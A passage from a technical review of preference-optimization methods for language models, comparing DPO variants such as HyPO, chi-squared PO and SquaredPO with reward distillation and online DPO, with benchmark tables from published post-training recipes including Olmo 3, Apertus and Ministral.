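Cho and colleagues tested models on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The scores are percentages.

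| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO + likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO came first every time, but each method had a single run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so one score has a standard error of about 2 points. Adding the likelihood term gave slightly lower scores than plain DPO in math, as did DPO-Positive on IFEval with the larger model. These differences are too small to show that either change hurts performance.

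DPO-Shift has a clearer cost. For the gradients above, the chosen response rises only if $f$ is below 0.5, and at that value the log ratio grows a quarter as fast as under DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a single training step whenever the two gradients overlap enough for a lower $f$ to help the chosen response but not so much that it also helps the ratio. In a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. Their MT-Bench scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, show what a low $f$ does to quality:

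| $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the rejected response's weight lowered the score by 0.4 points on one model and 0.7 on the other. The trials also included values of $f$ that rose or fell during training, for 16 settings per model in all. Seven settings beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, so some of the best scores may be due to luck, given how many settings were tried. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text.

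With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO, so the typical probability of each token in those responses was 0.22 instead of 0.05. Although this setting kept the probability of chosen responses from falling, neither model's own answers scored higher than DPO's on MT-Bench.

### Measuring the KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples

HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues built by adding a reverse KL term to DPO, controls the policy on the responses it actually writes. It minimizes

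$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term pushes down the probability of sampled responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference, in proportion to the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.

The KL term resolves the ambiguity about C more neutrally than the likelihood term does. With a small $\lambda$, HyPO keeps the ratio of A to B that the labels imply and otherwise stays as close to the reference as possible. The resulting policy is about (0.643, 0.142, 0.215), with C near its original 0.2. The average reward rises from 0.90 to 1.07 if C is worth 2, and from −0.50 to −0.43 if C is worth −5. HyPO avoids a large mistake in either case, but it cannot learn that C is the best response when C is worth 2.

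Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summarization for one epoch, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The 6.1-point gain on the larger model is well outside the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. On the smaller model, both standard deviations were about 2.5 points, so the gain there is less certain. In five-epoch runs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did.

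The chat experiment trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Both methods lowered GSM8K accuracy by about one point, so HyPO's KL term did not prevent every loss on ordinary tasks.

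HyPO is also one of the few repairs that its designers compared with online training. Song and colleagues report that its summarization win rate is below PPO's in earlier published results. They suggest that PPO's learned reward function may generalize better, which fits the experiments on explicit reward models. HyPO needs no reward model or value network (the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards), but it is less simple than DPO because the policy must generate text throughout training.

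### Why the KL penalty is weak where data are scarce

Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak and propose penalizing a different measure. In the earlier example, moving about 10% of the probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts adds only about 1.1 to the reverse KL.

They measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by the average

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

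The same move adds about 10,000 to this average, $\mathcal{C}^\pi$. The learned reward's average error on the policy's responses can be up to roughly $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}$ times its typical error on the reference's responses. $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, up to a constant and a factor of 2, so a penalty on this divergence is largest for the policies whose responses the learned reward could misjudge most.

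Their method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. With $\rho$ again standing for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it replaces $\log\rho$ in the implicit reward with

$$\phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

and clips the difference between the two rewards in a pair. The first part comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. The logarithm is necessary because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the algebra that turns a reward into a policy no longer works.

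If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's probability by about $e^{R/\beta}$, while the mixed penalty limits this factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two factors are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ pairs sampled from the reference policy and a suitable $\beta$, the $\chi$PO policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

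$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express, and $V$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. This is the pessimistic guarantee mentioned earlier, which requires good coverage of $\pi^*$ alone. A developer who does not know $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ cannot choose the ideal $\beta$, and the guarantee then weakens from $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}$ to $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$.

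Their illustration has four possible responses. The reference model generates a safe response with a reward of 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 49% of the time. It generates each of the other two 0.5% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. Suppose the only candidate reward functions are the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

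| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.22$ | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| $\chi$PO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO with the lower $\beta$ does worse than no training. A better choice of $\beta$ removes most of the difference, so this example alone doesn't show that DPO itself is at fault. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every $\beta$, and they show that adding a likelihood term doesn't help there. Each response in the data has the same probability under both candidate policies, so likelihood cannot distinguish them. This negative result depends on such a restricted set of policies, and the likelihood term does have a guarantee when the set also includes mixtures of its policies.

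The guarantee for $\chi$PO needs its own strong assumption, that implicit rewards differ by at most $V$ across all responses, including unseen ones. The loss does not enforce this bound, and clipping affects only responses in the pairs. If the data compare only A and B and each response has a free parameter, the $\chi$PO loss leaves C undetermined, as DPO does. The assumption resembles the bound on reward-model scores in Song and colleagues' analysis of RLHF.

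### A penalty designed against displacement

Pipano and colleagues studied the family of divergences of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\rho(y))$. The 37% limit described earlier is a special case, which applies to optima of an objective that penalizes only responses in the data. In general, the limit is the ratio $\rho$ at which $f$ is lowest, provided that this ratio is at most 1. For $\chi$PO, the limit is 57%.

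Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(\rho) = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which is lowest at a ratio of 1. The implicit reward becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{\log\rho}{\rho}$$

They describe this as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$ that grows when a response becomes less likely, which should raise a chosen response's probability again after it falls.

The formula also makes SquaredPO stop changing the policy much sooner than DPO does. With $\beta = 0.01$, cutting the rejected response to 1% of its reference probability lowers the loss to about 0.01. DPO at the same $\beta$ needs the log ratio to grow by 460, a hundred times as much. Raising the probability of the chosen response adds little to its implicit reward, which peaks at $0.37\beta$, when the response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference, and then declines.

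The trial used the same four epochs of summarization training described earlier. These are win rates against the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Epochs | DPO | $\chi$PO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO made displacement much milder. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 4.2% kept losing it through the fourth, compared with 99.6% under DPO. But SquaredPO was never more than a point better than the untrained model. Its stability may come largely from changing the policy less, and a larger $\beta$ might have stabilized DPO too. After one epoch, when many developers would stop, DPO had the highest win rate of the three, though the differences were not significant. One-epoch scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were also nearly equal, with DPO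 slightly ahead.

Changing the divergence may leave another limitation in place. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, IPO and versions with other convex divergences, cannot improve prompts where the reference policy is poor without worsening prompts where it is already ideal. An "ideal" policy here can be one that reflects preferences in proportion. In the three-response example, that policy is (0.245, 0.090, 0.665), and DPO with $\beta = 1$ would move it to (0.117, 0.016, 0.867). RLHF would make the same change, so this limitation does not explain the gap between RLHF and DPO. The limitation matters to developers who want varied answers, although the change raises the average reward in the example from 1.58 to 1.85.

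### Giving the policy finite targets

Reward distillation returns to an explicit reward model but keeps training offline. Fisch and colleagues fit a reward model $r$ to the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

These targets are always finite, unlike DPO's. A pessimistic version adds the forward KL from the reference policy. The paper shows that this is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case among a set of plausible reward models.

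They tested the method on summarization data with a deliberate length bias. A reward model trained on human preferences relabeled the pairs, and its labels, treated as the true preferences, favored the longer summary in 61% of cases. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, with the share won by the longer summary ranging from 20% to 80%. When that share was 50% or less, and so misrepresented the true preference for longer summaries, every version with distillation significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. Adding the forward KL to DPO without distillation brought no comparable benefit.

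An ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases generally gave the best results on these misleading sets. During training, the policy often matched the model whose bias was opposite to that of the dataset. This method works when developers already know which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model did not improve results.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the benefit nearly disappeared. The ensemble beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2%. When distillation from a single reward model was compared directly with DPO, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties.

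Distillation alone also leaves C undetermined if the policy trains only on pairs of A and B. The summarization trial reused the original pairs instead of having the reward model score new ones, and it had no online run. Zhang and colleagues ran the closest available test of distillation against online training. Their related method, DP3O, achieved about half of iterated DPO's gain without fresh samples.

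## What developers' published training recipes do

Many developers of open models describe their preference data in technical reports, and a few also test the alternatives. In the newest recipes, some developers train on fresh samples from the policy, while others use preference pairs written entirely by other models.

### Training on the model's own responses

The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its first Apertus models in a single stage after supervised fine-tuning, using existing reward models and a written charter of values (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a longer sequence: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, DPO, and a final stage that trains the model to follow the charter.

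The developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model using only online DPO, with 12 fresh responses per prompt and a judge model that scored how well each one served the request. They also compared offline and online DPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, using eight responses per prompt for the online run. Multi-IF extends IFEval's instruction-following test to multi-turn conversations.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
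|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Offline DPO left the IFEval score unchanged, while online DPO raised it by almost six points. Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though the latter had programs to check the constraints and the DPO judge did not. The online run also received new labels on every response, so comparing it with offline DPO doesn't separate the value of fresh responses from the value of the extra judgements.

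The same method failed at first on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose responses became short and brittle, so the developers ran offline DPO before online DPO. The two stages raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 at the checkpoint after reinforcement learning to 59.4, and kept both instruction-following scores within a point of that checkpoint's. Average response length rose from 253 to 495 tokens, which may account for part of the AlpacaEval gain. In trials by Sun and colleagues, Zephyr also did best when trained first on a fixed dataset and then on its own samples.

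*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one epoch of DPO on over 100,000 pairs. For writing tasks, an in-house reward model scored sampled responses. People constructed and labeled the pairs for instruction-following constraints. For safety, the developers considered both human-written refusals and refusals generated by the model itself. The human-written ones were unlikely under the fine-tuned model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Self-generated refusals avoided both problems. However, self-generated pairs can still do harm when both responses are refusals, as the refusal experiment described earlier showed.

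Mistral's small models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, end their training with online DPO. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the general-purpose models go straight from supervised fine-tuning to online DPO, while the reasoning models go through GRPO in between. At each step of online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. Like DP3O, the method trains on probabilities instead of binary labels.

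Online sampling was particularly useful against responses that repeat themselves endlessly, since pairs written by other models would seldom contain this model's own loops. The developers automatically labeled any looping response as the loser. They state that online DPO aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, but they give no scores for the offline version. For the reasoning models, adding online DPO after GRPO substantially raised the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, although it did better in internal human evaluations.

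### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took nearly the opposite approach with Olmo 3. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each prompt, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The labels depended only on which model wrote each response, so nobody compared the two. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the study of learning from contrast described earlier.

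Ai2 built preference pairs for 200,000 prompts to train its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. It trained the model on them for one epoch, then used reinforcement learning. Ai2 tested the pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development model, and the averages below cover ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
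| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 before preference training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training Olmo 3 to imitate the chosen responses lowered all ten scores, but DPO on the same responses, paired with rejected ones, raised the average by 2.6 points. The rejected responses must therefore have supplied useful information. The developers suspect that imitation had little to add because Olmo 3 had already learned from better examples during supervised fine-tuning.

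DPO also prepared the model well for reinforcement learning. In another test, the average rose from 70.1 to 72.7 with DPO alone, to 71.9 with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and to 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. These are single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct, so it did more than make the model's usual answers more frequent.

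Wholly off-policy pairs can therefore improve a capable model. But most of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning examples came from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same Qwen family. The policy had already learned to write somewhat like the models that produced the pairs, which may have protected it from the damage that unfamiliar text can cause. The comparisons also didn't include a run on Olmo 3's own samples, so they can't show whether on-policy pairs would have worked better.

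### Combining the strong-weak pairs with judged pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the general-purpose model, Ai2 added pairs labeled by GPT-4.1. It first tried to update its OLMo 2 pipeline, in which a judge ranks responses from many models. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
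| None | 51.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

New pairs made with better models and a better judge gave no average gain over the old pairs. The developers think nearly all the new responses were good, so the pairs had too little contrast. Using deliberately worse rejected responses, in strong-weak pairs, did help. Combining the two kinds of pair scored 2.8 points higher than using strong-weak pairs alone, but about two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

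The final dataset had about 260,000 pairs, including some multi-turn conversations, and reinforcement learning again followed DPO. Larger models usually write longer responses, so in the chat and multi-turn data the developers kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also tuned the amount of data. In trials with strong-weak pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

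### Shortcuts in the strong-weak pairs

A policy can learn to recognize the stronger model's style instead of its quality. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%. A classifier that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both or neither response has them, will identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove the general formula. If the two models show a feature with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, the classifier's accuracy is

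$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Adding more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this accuracy. With a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the shortcut is less reliable.

One experiment kept the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the responses with ones from various strong-weak pairs of models. The original data, with responses from several models and labels from an AI judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.8 points, while the strong-weak pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. On IFEval, the changes were +7.8 and −0.3, respectively. For one pair of models, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected math responses almost perfectly.

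*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that the original dataset had another advantage, because Ai2 built it on-policy for its own fine-tuned model. This cannot fully explain the dataset's better results, since it also improved six models from other families, for which it was off-policy, while pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B made half of those models worse.

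Curci and colleagues then sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and labeled each model's responses by its tier. Compared with using single pairs of models, this raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but it did not help Mistral-7B. The results remained well below those for the judged data.

The Olmo 3 developers found the reverse in their own comparison, where training on strong-weak pairs gave a score of 57.6, against 55.5 for OLMo 2 pairs. They trained a stronger model on different prompts, and that model may have had less to learn from the older judged responses. The two studies' results are more similar on instruction following. Training on strong-weak pairs alone lowered IFEval scores by more than four points for both Olmo 3 models and slightly for OLMo 2 1B. For Olmo 3 Instruct, adding judged pairs almost restored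 the original score.

It is also unclear what a policy learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports training Nemotron-8B on four versions of a dataset of paired math answers, all written by Nemotron-4B. The versions covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers, including incorrect answers chosen over correct ones. Results from the best and worst versions differed by only 1.1 points, and pairs of two incorrect answers still improved the model. The paper suggests that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate correct solutions, but that doesn't explain why training worked almost as well when the rejected answers were correct.

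### Earlier recipes and a purely offline one

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training. In each round, people compared responses from recent versions of the model, and Meta ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO required less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval.

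Ai2's Tülu 3, also from 2024, used one round of DPO followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. According to the slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, Tülu 3 used a pool of 22 models and a GPT-4o judge, while the simpler strong-weak recipe needs two models and no judge. Ai2 found that adding responses from its own fine-tuned model gave a better average result than using outside models alone. This supports mixing on-policy and off-policy responses, but it doesn't show that on-policy pairs are enough by themselves.

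*Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a training sequence similar to the one Apertus later used for its largest model. After offline DPO, the developers ran two rounds with fresh data. In each round, the latest model generated 16 responses to every prompt, and a reward model selected a pair.

Developers still use fully offline training for specialized models. Ai2's AstaBrief-8B writes cited reports from excerpts of scientific papers, and Ai2 trained it using only supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO. Seven models from other companies, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote the reports in its preference data. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 compared the reports in pairs, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which both judges agreed.

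### What the choice of a recipe is evidence for

Published recipes show what developers considered worth the resources, and generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute. During reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, 20 groups of processors generated responses while eight trained the model. Strong-weak pairs, which match a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, avoid this repeated work because developers generate them once and need no judge to rank them. Llama 3's developers, however, paid for new human comparisons in every round.

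Habit and the availability of models and data also affect the choice. *Olmo 3* explains that few open models with visible reasoning were available to fill a larger pool, which made the older judged pipeline less suitable for Olmo 3 Think. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a developer's post, says the team arrived at a method very similar to the one Hugging Face had used for SmolLM3. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that little good public data exists for reinforcement learning and that some other new labs buy closed datasets. A small developer may therefore choose offline DPO because it cannot afford or obtain the alternative.

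The order of the stages is equally hard to interpret. Ai2 runs DPO before reinforcement learning, while in the training of Apertus 1.5 and the Ministral reasoning models it comes after, and none of the scores cited here compares the two orders directly. Each order has a plausible purpose. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the final reinforcement learning stage raised the MATH score from 86.6 to 93.4 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.7 to 59.8. Online DPO at the end can recover that kind of loss in chat quality, as it did for the Ministral reasoning models.

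A gain from reinforcement learning after DPO does not show that two-stage RLHF beats DPO on the same preference data, either. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used programs and a judge model to score new responses, which added information that the original pairs lacked. It also had no KL penalty, so its objective differed from the one that DPO is supposed to match.

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers and that the open literature has large gaps. Outsiders can still examine the data behind a fully open model. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used Ai2's open post-training data and models to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose too little about the preference data behind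 their leading models for outsiders to do the same, or even to tell how much those models depend on offline pairs.
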